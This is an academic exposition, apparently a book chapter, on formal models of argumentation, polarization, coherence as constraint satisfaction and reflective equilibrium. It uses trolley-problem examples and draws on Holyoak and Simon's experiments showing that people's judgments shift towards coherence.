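The source accepts the conclusion in every case, so no agent gives up its position because of an argument it introduced. Undercutting is the only strategy that always makes the target change its mind, because the target accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. When Betz's agents cannot find an argument that fits their strategy, they use a random one.

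### How arguments break and build agreement

Betz measures the agreement between two agents as the share of sentences on which they take the same side. An argument can increase this share, but it can also separate people who agree about everything. Suppose two people accept all four trolley sentences, including s2, the judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley, and s4, the principle against killing one person to save others. Someone then points out that s2 implies the negation of s4. Each of them can restore consistency by giving up either sentence, and the two changes are equally small. If they choose independently and at random, there is a 50% chance that they choose differently and end up disagreeing about two of the four sentences.

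In the long run, exchanging arguments leads to agreement, because each argument can only remove consistent positions. With 20 sentences there are about a million complete positions. At a density of 0.4, 4,096 of them are consistent, at 0.8 only 16 are, and at 1 only one is left, so everyone must hold it.

Betz first tested the simple hypothesis that agreement depends on how much the agents agreed at the start and on the density the debate has reached. In his random debates, the arrangement of the remaining consistent positions also mattered. Two positions are neighbours if they differ on one sentence. In a *compact* debate the consistent positions form one connected group, while in a *fragmented* debate they form several separate groups. Two agents in the same group move closer together as it shrinks.

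He compared 78 pairs of agents in fragmented debates with 76 pairs in compact ones, all of whom agreed on more than 80% of the sentences at a density of 0.4. In both groups, average agreement fell as the density rose to between 0.5 and 0.6. In the fragmented debates it then climbed above 95% by a density of 0.8. In the compact debates it recovered more slowly and caught up only at about 0.9. People who largely agree may therefore have to argue for a long time before they agree more than they did at the outset, and may agree less if they stop halfway.

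Real debates probably don't get that far. In Kopecky's simulations, an argument counts as valid if at least one complete position remains consistent with all the arguments so far. The agents could introduce an argument from s1 and s4 to s2, although s4 implies the opposite of s2. Because their arguments don't have to match the real logical relations between sentences, they can always increase the density. The real arguments among the four trolley sentences only reach a density of about 0.21. To increase it further, people would have to introduce new sentences, and each of these adds positions as well as arguments.

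### What "truth" means in a debate

Agreement is valuable as evidence only if agents tend to agree on what is true. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, García and colleagues (2025) represent the truth within Betz's framework as a complete position, chosen at random and unknown to the agents. An agent's accuracy is the share of sentences on which it agrees with that position, so random positions have an average accuracy of 0.5.

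Handfield and colleagues then assume that valid arguments never exclude the true position. This is reasonable, because a valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. But it also means that every argument removes only false positions, so if the agents continue until one position remains, it must be the true one. The simulation cannot provide independent evidence that argument leads to truth, since that follows from the assumption. It can show how quickly the agents reach the true position, and what happens when they stop early or make mistakes.

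Progress may be slow, because a refuted agent learns only that its position as a whole is wrong, not which part. Suppose an agent is right about two of three sentences, and an argument excludes its position but none of the neighbouring ones. If the agent then changes its mind about one sentence at random, it has a one in three chance of reaching the truth and otherwise ends up right about only one sentence. Handfield and colleagues use this uncertainty to defend agents who change as little as possible, since a bigger change would be no better informed.

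Their agents argue in pairs and choose among 17 strategies, one of which is to refuse to debate. Each of the other 16 combines a rule for premises with a rule for the conclusion, and each rule refers to what one of the debaters accepts or rejects. Unlike the agents in Betz's simulations, an agent may argue from its own beliefs to a conclusion that it rejects, which refutes its own position. When both agents argue this way and make no errors, they reach the truth fastest for almost all lengths of debate.

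Agents do not always choose the best strategy for finding the truth, because changing one's mind has a cost. If an agent ends with *v* true beliefs after changing its mind *d* times, counting each sentence separately, its payoff is

u = w · v − d,

where the weight *w* is the number of changes it would accept for one more true belief. The researchers looked for *equilibria* in the sense of game theory, which are pairs of strategies that neither agent would gain by abandoning alone. They give examples for debates that continue after each turn with a probability of 0.8. When *w* is 9.5, both agents refute themselves in the best equilibrium. When *w* is 4.5, only one does, while the other uses a gentler strategy and benefits from its partner's work. When *w* is 2.5, at least one agent refuses to debate in every equilibrium that does not involve randomizing, so nobody learns anything.

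Caring more about the truth makes the pair less accurate within a narrow range of weights on truth, between those at which agents refuse to debate and those at which they join. In this range, the agents randomize between strategies, and each must keep the other indifferent between its options. As one agent values the truth more, the other must help it less often to keep it indifferent.

The results also change if agents sometimes accept invalid arguments. Once such an argument excludes the true position, later arguments can lead agents further from it. In long debates with errors, agents therefore do better to run out of arguments than to refute each other until one position is left. When errors are frequent, refusing to debate becomes the dominant strategy over much of the range that Handfield and colleagues examined. A group that reasons carelessly could thus agree completely on a false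 position, and its members could not tell from the debate that it was false.

More truth does not always bring more agreement, either. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* describes a different argumentation model, for decisions in which people have conflicting stakes. If their fully informed preferences differ, they can agree only when at least some of them are misinformed. This conflict between truth and agreement cannot arise in Betz's framework, because the true position is the same for everyone.

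### Strategies that divide a group

Kopecky leaves truth out and asks how arguments distribute opinions across a group. Average agreement is a poor guide to this. If 50 agents form two camps of 25 that contradict each other on every sentence, their average agreement is 0.49. If they hold random positions, it is about 0.5, although there are no camps at all. Kopecky therefore uses three measures of *polarization*:

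- *Dispersion* is the standard deviation of the distances between agents.
- *Group divergence* compares each agent's average distance to members of its own group with its average distance to everyone else, and averages the difference over all agents. A clustering algorithm finds the groups. The value is 1 for the two opposed camps.
- *Group consensus* is the average agreement within groups.

In the main experiment, 50 agents with random initial positions debated 20 sentences, using arguments with two or three premises. At each step the program picked a source and a target at random, regardless of how similar they were. All agents used the same strategy throughout a run in four of the conditions, while in the fifth the source picked one of the four strategies at random each time. Kopecky ran 1,000 debates per condition and stopped each at a density of 0.8, which took an average of 91 to 131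 arguments, depending on the condition. The table shows mean group divergence at that point, and includes results from a smaller version of the experiment.

| Strategy | 50 agents, 20 sentences | 20 agents, 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Fortify | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Random mixture | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Undercut | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Convert | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Polarization generally rose as the agents argued, but it rose most when they started from their own premises. Kopecky calls attacking and fortifying *egocentric* strategies, and calls converting and undercutting *allocentric* because they begin with what the other person believes. In the main experiment, 43% of the attack debates ended with a divergence of at least 0.4, compared with 19% of the convert debates. Divergence stayed below 0.2 in 0.8% of the attack debates and 16% of the convert debates.

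Group consensus rose with density under every strategy, with a correlation above 0.9. This is unsurprising, since at a density of 0.8 the 50 agents hold at most 16 positions between them. The strategies differ in how far apart the groups end up. An egocentric argument affects only people who already share the source's premises, so it probably brings the source's allies closer together without changing its opponents' views.

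Kopecky also started some debates with two camps that disagreed about every sentence. Under the egocentric strategies, the camps never moved. The opposing camp rejects every premise that a source accepts, so the source's arguments don't require that camp to revise anything. The source's own camp already accepts the conclusion, so it has nothing to revise either. Under the convert strategy, the source can use premises that the opposing camp accepts to reach a conclusion that it rejects. Everyone in that camp must then change at least one belief, and because the camps begin as exact opposites, the first change that each member makes brings them closer to the other camp. Divergence fell quickly under this strategy.

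### Is this polarization rational?

In two earlier models, by Mäs and Flache and by Banisch and Olbrich, agents polarize only if they prefer to talk to agents like themselves. Other models rely on limited memory or on bias in how agents evaluate what others tell them. Kopecky's *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation* (2024) argues that polarization can arise without any of these conditions. His agents forget nothing, accept every valid argument whoever offers it, and keep their beliefs consistent. In his dissertation, *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (2025), Kopecky concludes that polarization among people is not automatically evidence that any of them reasons badly.

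The claim that the agents are rational is convincing for how they listen, but their way of speaking is harder to call rational. Someone who wants to find out whether a bystander may divert a trolley has reason to look for arguments against her own view, and none of the four strategies allows this. This objection does not undermine Kopecky's conclusion about blame, however, because a person can argue for what she believes without reasoning badly, and the mixture of strategies also produced polarization.

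Another doubt concerns the random choices. In the 2022 experiments, an agent who sees that s2 and s4 conflict must keep one and reject the other, even if it has no reason to prefer either. A reasonable person might suspend judgment about both, and if everyone did so there would be fewer opinions to polarize. *Polarisation dynamics in agent-based debate models* summarizes later simulations in which agents start with partial positions and new sentences enter the debate as it goes on. These simulations no longer assume that everyone has a view about everything from the beginning, but agents must still choose when several repairs are equally small.

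Kopecky's 2022 results also depend on when he measures polarization. He stops at a density of 0.8, while the debates are unfinished. If the agents went on until only one position remained, all polarization would disappear. This limits the claim, but it is still interesting because real debates are usually unfinished too. The polarization is also moderate, which Kopecky welcomes because it leaves room for other causes, such as people's preference for like-minded company.

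Groups that remain divided often vote, but the majority positions can be inconsistent with one another even when each member's view is consistent. Suppose three people discuss whether the bystander on the bridge may push the large man. The first accepts that nobody may use a person as a means, that pushing the man would use him as a means, and therefore that the bystander must not push. The second accepts only the principle, the third accepts only the claim about pushing, and both would allow the push. Majorities then accept both premises and reject the conclusion. In the simulations in Kopecky's dissertation, the probability of such an inconsistent majority was strongly associated with the diversity of opinions in the group but not with its polarization. A group split into two well-defined camps may therefore reach a consistent collective view more easily than a group whose members all think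 differently.

### Agents that write their own arguments

Sentences in these simulations are only labels, so the agents cannot find one argument more plausible or better expressed than another. Betz (2021), in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, tried to overcome this limitation with a language model. His agents have a simple belief system and exchange reasons and claims in English. When they only read contributions and updated their beliefs, they behaved like the agents in earlier formal models, polarizing if they favoured reasons that confirmed their opinions or listened mainly to similar agents. Once they began to write contributions themselves, the course of the conversation depended mostly on their properties as authors. Simulations that draw arguments at random from a fixed stock may miss this effect because they leave out who thinks of which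 argument.

Language models can now play both sides of a discussion. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), one agent defends an opinion with arguments it has not used before. The other then states whether it accepts, rejects or ignores that opinion, and why. After a rejection, the first agent replies once more.

Populations of these agents consistently moved towards agreement, unlike Kopecky's. But the opinions they accepted most readily depended on how the discussion was framed, and they often produced fallacious arguments. The assumption that arguments never exclude the truth therefore fails here, and agreement among such agents is weak evidence of which opinion is correct. It may depend more on the framing and the language model's dispositions.

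### Consistency without principles

The agents in Betz's and Kopecky's formal debates change their minds for reasons, but they do not seek a reflective equilibrium. They have no theory, and no sentence in their positions counts as a principle that explains the others. An agent who accepts s1, s2 and s3 and rejects s4 holds a consistent position and has no reason to revise it until someone offers an argument against it. The agent in Beisbart and colleagues' model, by contrast, looks for a principle even when she is alone, which is how she came to give up her judgment about the switch.

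Debating agents also do not try to stay faithful to their initial positions. At each step, they change their current position as little as possible. Suppose an agent gives up s2 because it conflicts with s4, and a later argument makes it give up s4 as well. The only reason for rejecting s2 is gone, but the agent still rejects it, because taking it back would be an unnecessary change. A person trying to stay faithful to her initial commitments would have a reason to return to s2.

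Debate in these models is more like keeping one's beliefs consistent than like reflection. One could combine the two kinds of model by letting agents look for a new equilibrium after each argument. New arguments could then lead agents to better theories as well as to consistent positions, and simulations could test whether they also bring different agents' theories closer together. This would not help the two people from the trolley example whose equilibria contradict each other about the switch, because they already know all the same arguments. Neither can change the other's mind until one of them thinks of a new argument or principle.

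## Coherence as constraint satisfaction

The models described so far connect sentences only through valid arguments. A looser approach allows any relation that makes two sentences fit together or clash, such as explanation or analogy, and lets these relations differ in strength. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt gave this approach its standard form in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997). An agent in their model decides about all the sentences at once, instead of looking for a theory or replying to arguments.

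### Elements, constraints and divisions

A *coherence problem* consists of a finite set of *elements* and a set of weighted *constraints* between pairs of them. The elements are usually sentences, but they can also be concepts, goals, actions or parts of an image. A positive constraint connects two elements that fit together, for instance because one explains the other. A negative constraint connects two that resist fitting together, for instance because they contradict each other. The agent divides the elements into a set A that she accepts and a set R that she rejects. Her division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements on the same side, and a negative constraint if it puts them on opposite sides. Its coherence is

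W(A, R) = the sum of the weights of all constraints that the division satisfies,

and the problem is to find the division with the highest W. Often no division satisfies every constraint, so Thagard and Verbeurgt treat the constraints as desirable, not as strict requirements.

They apply this definition to many problems. A reader of "the pen is in the bank" chooses the meanings of two words that go best together. Someone who hears about a Mafia nun has to reconcile what she expects of nuns with what she expects of the Mafia. The definition also fits Goodman's rules and inferences and Rawls's principles and judgments. In both cases, the positive constraints come from justification and the negative ones come from inconsistency.

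### Mirror images

In the trolley example, s4 (the principle against killing one person to save others) implies s1 and s3 and contradicts s2, the judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley. This gives positive constraints between s4 and s1 and between s4 and s3, and a negative constraint between s4 and s2, each assigned weight 1. An agent can satisfy all three constraints either by accepting s1, s3 and s4 and rejecting s2, or by accepting s2 and rejecting the rest.

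In every coherence problem of this kind, swapping A and R leaves a division's score unchanged, because whether a constraint is satisfied depends only on whether its two elements are on the same side. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out in *Coherence*, a chapter of a textbook on modelling in cognitive science, that this is implausible as an account of belief. If people reversed all their beliefs, so that they thought the moon was made of cheese, they would be exactly as coherent as before.

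To prevent this, the model has to favour some elements. Thagard and Verbeurgt call a coherence problem *pure* if it favours none, *foundational* if the agent must accept the favoured elements whatever else she believes, and *discriminating* if she has a reason to accept them but may still reject them. Blokpoel and van Rooij express the discriminating version by adding a weight to the score for each favoured element that the agent accepts. A modeller can get the same result by linking each favoured element to a special evidence element that the agent always accepts.

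Favouring some elements does not always settle which elements to accept. A part of the network that has no connection to a favoured element can still be reversed without lowering the score. Ties can also arise when the favoured elements are on opposing sides. For example, if a person favours only s1 and s2, with equal weights below 1, accepting s2 alone scores the same as accepting s1, s3 and s4.

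### The trolley judgments again

Suppose the agent favours her three initial judgments s1, s2 and s3, each with weight *w*. The table shows the four most important divisions.

| Accepted | Rejected | Coherence | If w = 0.5 | If w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s3, s4 | s2 | 3 + 2w | 4 | 7 |
| s1, s2, s3, s4 | none | 2 + 3w | 3.5 | 8 |
| s1, s2, s3 | s4 | 1 + 3w | 2.5 | 7 |
| s2 | s1, s3, s4 | 3 + w | 3.5 | 5 |

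If *w* is below 1, in the best division she adopts the principle and drops her judgment about the switch. If *w* is above 1, in the best division she accepts all four sentences, although s2 and s4 contradict each other. The weight *w* plays roughly the same role as faithfulness in the optimization model, since it determines how strongly she holds on to her initial judgments. In both models, an agent who holds on to them strongly can end up with a contradiction.

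She never returns to her original view, in which she accepts s1, s2 and s3 and rejects s4. That view is consistent, but it always scores exactly 1 less than accepting everything, because constraints are symmetric and implication is not. Since s4 implies s1, it is inconsistent to accept s4 and reject s1, but consistent to accept s1 and reject s4. The positive constraint penalizes both equally. Each judgment that follows from s4 therefore counts as support for s4, which makes sense if s4 explains the judgment but not if it merely implies it.

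Accepting all four sentences is never best if contradiction carries a heavier penalty, with a weight above 2 on the constraint between s2 and s4. She then drops s2 if *w* is below 2. If she holds her judgments more firmly, with *w* above 2, she keeps all three and rejects s4. Thagard and Verbeurgt mention that a coherence theory of truth may need a stricter condition on negative constraints, because two inconsistent sentences can't both be true. A stricter condition also seems advisable for moral principles, but the modeller still has to decide how much a contradiction should count compared with an unexplained judgment.

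### Why the best division is hard to find

Four elements can be divided into accepted and rejected sets in 16 ways, which is few enough to check them all, but 100 elements can be divided in about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that there is probably no fast method that always finds the best division. Their proof uses *MAX CUT*, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups, which probably has no fast general solution either. MAX CUT is the same as a coherence problem in which every constraint is negative, so any fast method for solving coherence problems would also solve MAX CUT quickly.

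MAX CUT is *NP-complete*. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The coherence problem is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Thagard and Verbeurgt compare five algorithms, and only the exhaustive search through all divisions always finds the best division.

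The *incremental* algorithm takes the elements one at a time and puts each on whichever side satisfies more constraints at that moment, so its results depend on the order. Suppose *w* is 0.5. If the trolley agent considers s1, s3, s4 and then s2, she reaches the best division. If she considers s2, then s4, then the others, she accepts only s2. If she takes them in numerical order, she accepts s1, s2 and s3, then accepts s4 because it fits two of them and clashes with only one, which leaves her with a contradiction. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend the algorithm, but they suspect that it partly describes how people with limited attention and memory reason.

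The *greedy* algorithm starts with a random division and repeatedly moves the element that raises W the most, until no move raises W. If the trolley agent starts instead from her own judgments, with *w* below 1, she first accepts s4 and then drops s2, reaching the best division. But if the random start accepts only s2, moving any one element lowers W, and she stays there.

The *connectionist* algorithm, which Thagard used in his own programs, turns the problem into a simple neural network. Each element becomes a unit with an *activation* between −1 and 1. Each positive constraint becomes an excitatory link, with a positive weight, and each negative constraint an inhibitory link, with a negative weight. All units start with a small activation such as 0.01 and then change together, in repeated cycles. On each cycle, the net input to unit *j* is the sum of the activations of its neighbours,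 each multiplied by the weight of its link:

net_j = Σ_i w_ij · a_i(t).

The new activation is

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) · (1 − d) + net_j · (max − a_j(t)) if net_j > 0,

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) · (1 − d) + net_j · (a_j(t) − min) otherwise,

where *d* is a decay rate of, say, 0.05, and max and min are 1 and −1. Decay pulls every activation towards zero, while the net input pushes it towards one of the extremes. When the activations stop changing, the agent accepts the elements whose activation is above zero. An evidence unit, if there is one, keeps an activation of 1 throughout.

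Such a network is not guaranteed to settle, or to settle on the best division. In the trolley example, suppose each unit of constraint weight becomes a link of strength 0.05 and the decay rate *d* is also 0.05. If *w* is 0.5, s1, s3 and s4 settle at an activation of 0.5, and s2 settles at exactly 0. For any larger *w* the activation of s2 is positive, so the agent accepts all four sentences. By exact calculation, dropping s2 is better until *w* reaches 1, so for values between 0.5 and 1 the network settles on the contradictory view when it should drop s2. This happens because the evidence unit supports s2 at full strength, while s4 opposes it at only about half strength, since decay keeps the activation of s4 well below 1. If the decay rate is reduced to 0.01, the network accepts s2 only when *w* exceeds 0.9.

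*Semidefinite programming* guarantees a minimum expected score relative to the best possible one. It gives each element an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, rather than putting the element on one of two sides. Two elements with a positive constraint score more the closer their arrows are to pointing in the same direction, and two with a negative constraint score more the closer theirs are to pointing in opposite directions. A computer can find the best arrangement efficiently. A random plane through the origin then divides the arrows into two groups. Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed in 1994 that for MAX CUT the expected score is at least 0.878 of the best possible, where the best earlier guarantee had been 0.5. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the guarantee carries over to coherence problems.

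They also compared this method with the connectionist programs on existing examples and got equivalent results, except in the handling of ties. ECHO, Thagard's program for evaluating explanations, settled in fewer than 200 cycles on every network they tried, including some with more than 150 propositions. ARCS, a program that retrieves analogies, found *Romeo and Juliet* among 25 Shakespeare plays when given a representation of *West Side Story*. These results are encouraging, but in all of them the researchers chose how to represent the problem, and the trolley network shows that agreement on those examples need not extend to new ones.

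The difficulty of the problem also raises the question of whether the theory describes people. Wright argues in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* that Thagard and Verbeurgt face a dilemma. Either people find the most coherent division, and it is a mystery how they do so in a reasonable time, or they use quick approximations and are not, strictly speaking, maximizing coherence. A defender could answer that a theory can describe what a process approximates without claiming that the process always succeeds. But the strength of this answer depends on how good the approximation is, and experiments are needed to show whether people's judgments move towards coherence at all.

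### From scientific theories to capital punishment

ECHO implements a theory that Thagard developed in *Explanatory coherence* (1989) for choosing between scientific hypotheses. The theory has seven principles. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, what explains it, other hypotheses that help it explain something, and hypotheses that offer analogous explanations. Hypotheses clash when they contradict each other or compete to explain the same evidence. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own, which makes the problem a discriminating one. The philosopher Clark Glymour suggested replacing ECHO's calculation with a few simple equations, but when Thagard tried this, the equations favoured some propositions of Ptolemaic astronomy over Copernican ones.

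Thagard extended the approach to ethics in *Ethical coherence* (1998), where he combined four kinds of coherence. One of his cases was whether the Canadian murderer Paul Bernardo should be executed.

- *Deductive* coherence connects principles with the judgments that follow from them. The principle that killing a defenceless person is wrong supports the judgment that Bernardo should not be executed, while a principle that permits killing to prevent serious crime can support the opposite judgment.
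- *Explanatory* coherence connects factual hypotheses with evidence. Whether capital punishment deters murderers is a question of this kind.
- *Deliberative* coherence connects actions with the goals they serve. Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, had already described choosing a plan as choosing the most coherent one, and had written a program for it modelled on ECHO.
- *Analogical* coherence connects a case with similar cases on which people have firmer views. An opponent of the death penalty might compare an execution with other killings of people who cannot defend themselves.

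Thagard suggests that deliberative coherence, directed at the general good, can capture utilitarian concerns, and that deductive coherence can capture roughly Kantian ones. A single network can contain both. If new evidence undermines the hypothesis that executions deter murder, the hypothesis loses activation, the plan to execute loses support, and the principle against killing the defenceless faces less opposition. Daniels wanted background theories to have this kind of influence in a wide equilibrium. In the optimization model such theories are fixed, whereas in Thagard's the agent can revise them along with everything else.

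The case also involves relations among three elements, which the method cannot represent directly because each constraint connects only two. A principle about defenceless people implies nothing about Bernardo without the premise that he is defenceless, and executing him serves the goal of preventing crime only if executions deter. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their definition cannot handle inconsistencies that arise only among three or more sentences, and add that larger constraints are very difficult to compute with.

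An example is the inconsistent majority view about the large man on the bridge, which holds that nobody may use a person as a means, that pushing the man would use him as a means, and that the bystander may push him. Any two of these sentences are compatible, but all three together are not. If the modeller adds a negative constraint between each pair, the agent loses coherence by accepting two compatible sentences. If she adds none, the network does not represent the conflict. Arguments in a dialectical structure can represent such conflicts because they can have any number of premises.

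### Reflective equilibrium and norms in networks

Levent Yilmaz, Ana Franco-Watkins and Timothy Kroecker applied Thagard's theory to reflective equilibrium in 2017. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) report in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* that this work aimed to manage several moral principles in a context-sensitive way, both for an artificial ethical adviser and for the design of decision-making models. On this approach, a person has reached equilibrium when she accepts and rejects principles and judgments in the most coherent way. The network adjusts all its elements at once, rather than revising principles and judgments by turns as in the optimization model.

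Thagard and Verbeurgt regard the connectionist calculation of coherence as an answer to the old objection that justification by coherence is circular. Each activation depends on all its neighbours in the previous cycle, so there is no order of dependence. This explains how beliefs can support one another without an infinite regress, but not why mutual support should count as justification. The mirror-image problem suggests that it shouldn't unless something other than mutual support favours some of the beliefs.

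Sindhu Joseph and colleagues used coherence to model how artificial agents decide whether to adopt a *norm*, a rule that applies to a group. Their agents compete for a common resource, and one of them maximizes its coherence by violating the norm. A small example shows similar reasoning. A farmer's goal is to save her crops. Drawing extra water would serve that goal (a positive constraint of weight 2) but break a quota rule (a negative constraint of weight 1). The goal has weight *g* and the rule has weight *n*, both below 1. If she draws the water and rejects the rule, her coherence is 3 + *g*. If she adopts the rule and gives up both the water and the goal, it is 3 + *n*. She therefore obeys only if the rule matters more to her than the crops.

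Coherence has little effect on the agent's choice in this example. Her two options are symmetric, so the constraints favour neither, and the choice depends on the weights *g* and *n*. The constraints would matter more in a network with more beliefs, but an agent like this would still judge whether a norm deserves obedience only by how well it fits with what she already wants and believes.

### Do principles need a role of their own?

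Beisbart and colleagues criticized the earlier formal models of Thagard and of Yilmaz and colleagues for not separating commitments from theories. In their own model, a theory "accounts for" commitments, and they chose this term because the relation runs only from theory to commitments. In a constraint network, s4 and s1 are elements of the same kind, and s4 is a principle only in the sense that it has more links.

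The basic definition therefore doesn't reward a view for having few principles, or measure how good a theory is. Thagard and Verbeurgt express the coherence of a division as a fraction of the total weight of all constraints, which gives a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the network. For the trolley agent with *w* at 0.5, it is 4/4.5, or about 0.89. But they had no satisfactory measure for part of a network, such as Darwin's theory as opposed to creationism, and offered only the average activation of its elements as a rough substitute.

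A defender of constraint networks can reply that the difference in role between judgments and principles is a matter of weights. Judgments get weight from the evidence element, while principles gain support only by fitting the judgments. This asymmetry is not the one that Beisbart and colleagues want, but it can produce good results without any measure of systematicity. Suppose the modeller adds s5, the principle against killing one person as a means of saving others, with positive constraints of weight 1 to s1 and s3. The modeller also adds a negative constraint of weight 1.5 between s4 and s5, because they compete to explain the same judgments. If *w* is above 0.5, the best division accepts s1, s2, s3 and s5 and rejects s4. The agent keeps all three of her judgments and explains two of them by a plausible principle.

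In the optimization model, s2 had to serve as a second principle, which lowered the score, but in the network it can stand on its own. This result depends on the competition between s4 and s5, however, which is not a logical relation, since a person can consistently accept both. If that constraint had a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the agent would accept both principles, and for *w* above 1 she would also accept both s4 and s2, although they contradict each other. When choosing the constraints, the modeller does by hand much of what the optimization model does with an explicit measure of simplicity.

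### Millgram's objection

The philosopher Elijah Millgram conjectured in 1991 that the coherence problem was intractable and later worked with Thagard on the theory of deliberative coherence. He became one of the approach's main critics with an article published in 2000. According to Blokpoel and van Rooij, he objected that it confuses maximizing coherence with approximating truth.

The objection starts from the complexity result that no efficient method always finds the most coherent set of beliefs. Suppose that this set is likely to be true. A person with many beliefs must still settle for a set that is nearly as coherent, and that set may have little in common with the one she had reason to think true.

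In the trolley example, two such divisions can disagree about every sentence. If *w* is 0.1, the best division accepts s1, s3 and s4 and rejects s2, with a coherence of 3.2. The opposite division has a coherence of 3.1, which is 97% of the best score and well above the 87.8% that semidefinite programming guarantees on average. Blokpoel and van Rooij add that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer that differs from the best one on at most some fixed number of elements.

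Thagard replied to Millgram in 2012 and continued to defend the constraint account as a basis for theories in epistemology and ethics. The 1997 paper contains two possible answers. One is that the difficulty concerns the worst case and has not arisen in the networks researchers have built from actual scientific and legal disputes. This is reassuring if the evidence in such disputes clearly favours one side. It helps less with moral disputes, where people want a method because the considerations are nearly balanced, and where completely different views can therefore have similar scores.

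The other answer is that favoured elements connect the network to the world. Observations are partly caused by the things observed, so a theory that coheres with many of them has some claim to be true. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that this is harder to say for ethics, since it isn't obvious what would play the part of observation. They hope that some of the objectivity of factual beliefs will carry over to the moral judgments connected with them. That could work for the claim that executions deter murder, but it is hard to see how it would work for the claim that killing a defenceless person is wrong, because no observation would count for or against that claim in the same way.

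A version of Millgram's objection applies even if an equilibrium justifies beliefs without making them likely to be true. If only the most coherent view is justified, then the person who accepts s2 alone is wrong about every sentence by that standard, although her view is almost maximally coherent. If nearly maximal coherence is enough, then she and the person who accepts s4 are both justified, and the method permits opposite answers to every question in the example.

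## How people's judgments shift towards coherence

If people decide questions by constraint satisfaction, their opinions on separate points should come to fit together as they make up their minds. Evidence and arguments for the side they are coming to favour should seem stronger, and those for the other side weaker, even without new information. This change in evaluation is called a *coherence shift*. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for coherence shifts in students who acted as judges in an invented lawsuit.

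### Quest v. Smith

In the lawsuit, a software company called Quest sues one of its shareholders, Jack Smith, for libel. Quest was in financial trouble when Smith posted a pessimistic message about it on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The share price collapsed and the company went bankrupt. Smith did not know that Quest had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it. The two sides disagree about six points:

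- *Truth*: whether the message was well founded.
- *Cause*: whether the message or bad management ruined the company.
- *Motive*: whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors.
- *Regulation*: whether he broke a company rule that required him to notify the management first.
- *Speech*: whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet.
- *Analogy*: whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, to which libel law applies, or a telephone system, to which it does not.

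The students first rated their agreement with these points from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), without knowing that the points belonged together. Each question concerned a different company or person, or a general policy. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the same points again, this time as arguments made by Quest and Smith. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings so that positive numbers always favour Quest. The table shows the averages for their first experiment, with 48 students, and for a smaller one with 19 students, who read the case a week after their first ratings.

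| Group | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Experiment 1, decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Experiment 2, decided for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| Experiment 2, decided for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |

In the first experiment, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. The two groups started less than 0.6 points apart and ended almost 3 points apart. Although the students were almost evenly split, three quarters of them chose one of the two highest levels of confidence in their verdict, and only 5% chose one of the two lowest.

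Students' opinions on the six points also became more closely related. The average correlation between two points, which is 0 if the ratings are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, went from about 0.06 to about 0.42. The averages alone don't rule out a simpler process, in which each student found one argument decisive and kept her old opinions on everything else, but then the opinions would have remained unrelated. The change was clearest for the two analogies. At first, students mildly agreed with both. Afterwards, those who accepted one tended to reject the other, and the correlation between the two ratings fell from 0.28 to −0.65.

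Only one of the initial opinions predicted the verdict. Students who later decided for Quest had tended to agree that the law should regulate communications over the Internet (1.96 on average), while those who later decided for Smith had tended to disagree (−1.09). Holyoak and Simon suggest that some students' other opinions developed from this initial difference.

### Before or after the decision

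The psychologist Leon Festinger had held that people bring their opinions into line after making a decision, to justify it. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 students that another judge would soon rule on a related case, and that they should wait for that ruling before deciding. In the meantime, the students said which side they leaned towards and rated the six points. The experimenters then announced that no ruling would come, and the students gave their verdicts and rated the points again.

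The whole shift had taken place by the time of the interim ratings. Holyoak and Simon conclude that growing coherence helps produce the decision rather than merely following it. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the students stated their leaning before they rated the points, and some may already have chosen a side and begun to defend it. The main analysis also leaves out six students whose verdict differed from their leaning. The three who moved towards Quest changed their ratings to match, but the three who moved towards Smith did not, and the groups are too small to tell why. In a later study of a complex legal case, *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, participants who changed their preferred verdict re-evaluated the facts to suit the new one.

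That study also varied the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof. Both changes affected how many participants chose each verdict, but not the pattern of coherence shifts. These shifts raise a problem for criminal trials. Under a demanding standard, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, a juror can think that the defendant probably committed the crime and still acquit. But if her view of the evidence moves towards the verdict she favours, she is unlikely to stay in that position. She will tend to acquit because the evidence now looks weak, or convict because it now looks strong.

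### How far a shift spreads

In the first two experiments, students chose their own side, so something about the students, rather than coherence, might explain why their opinions moved together. In a third experiment, Holyoak and Simon influenced the verdict by varying what students read about Smith. Half of the 64 students read that he had a history of constructive criticism of companies in which he invested, and half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. In the first group, 28% decided for Quest, compared with 78% in the second.

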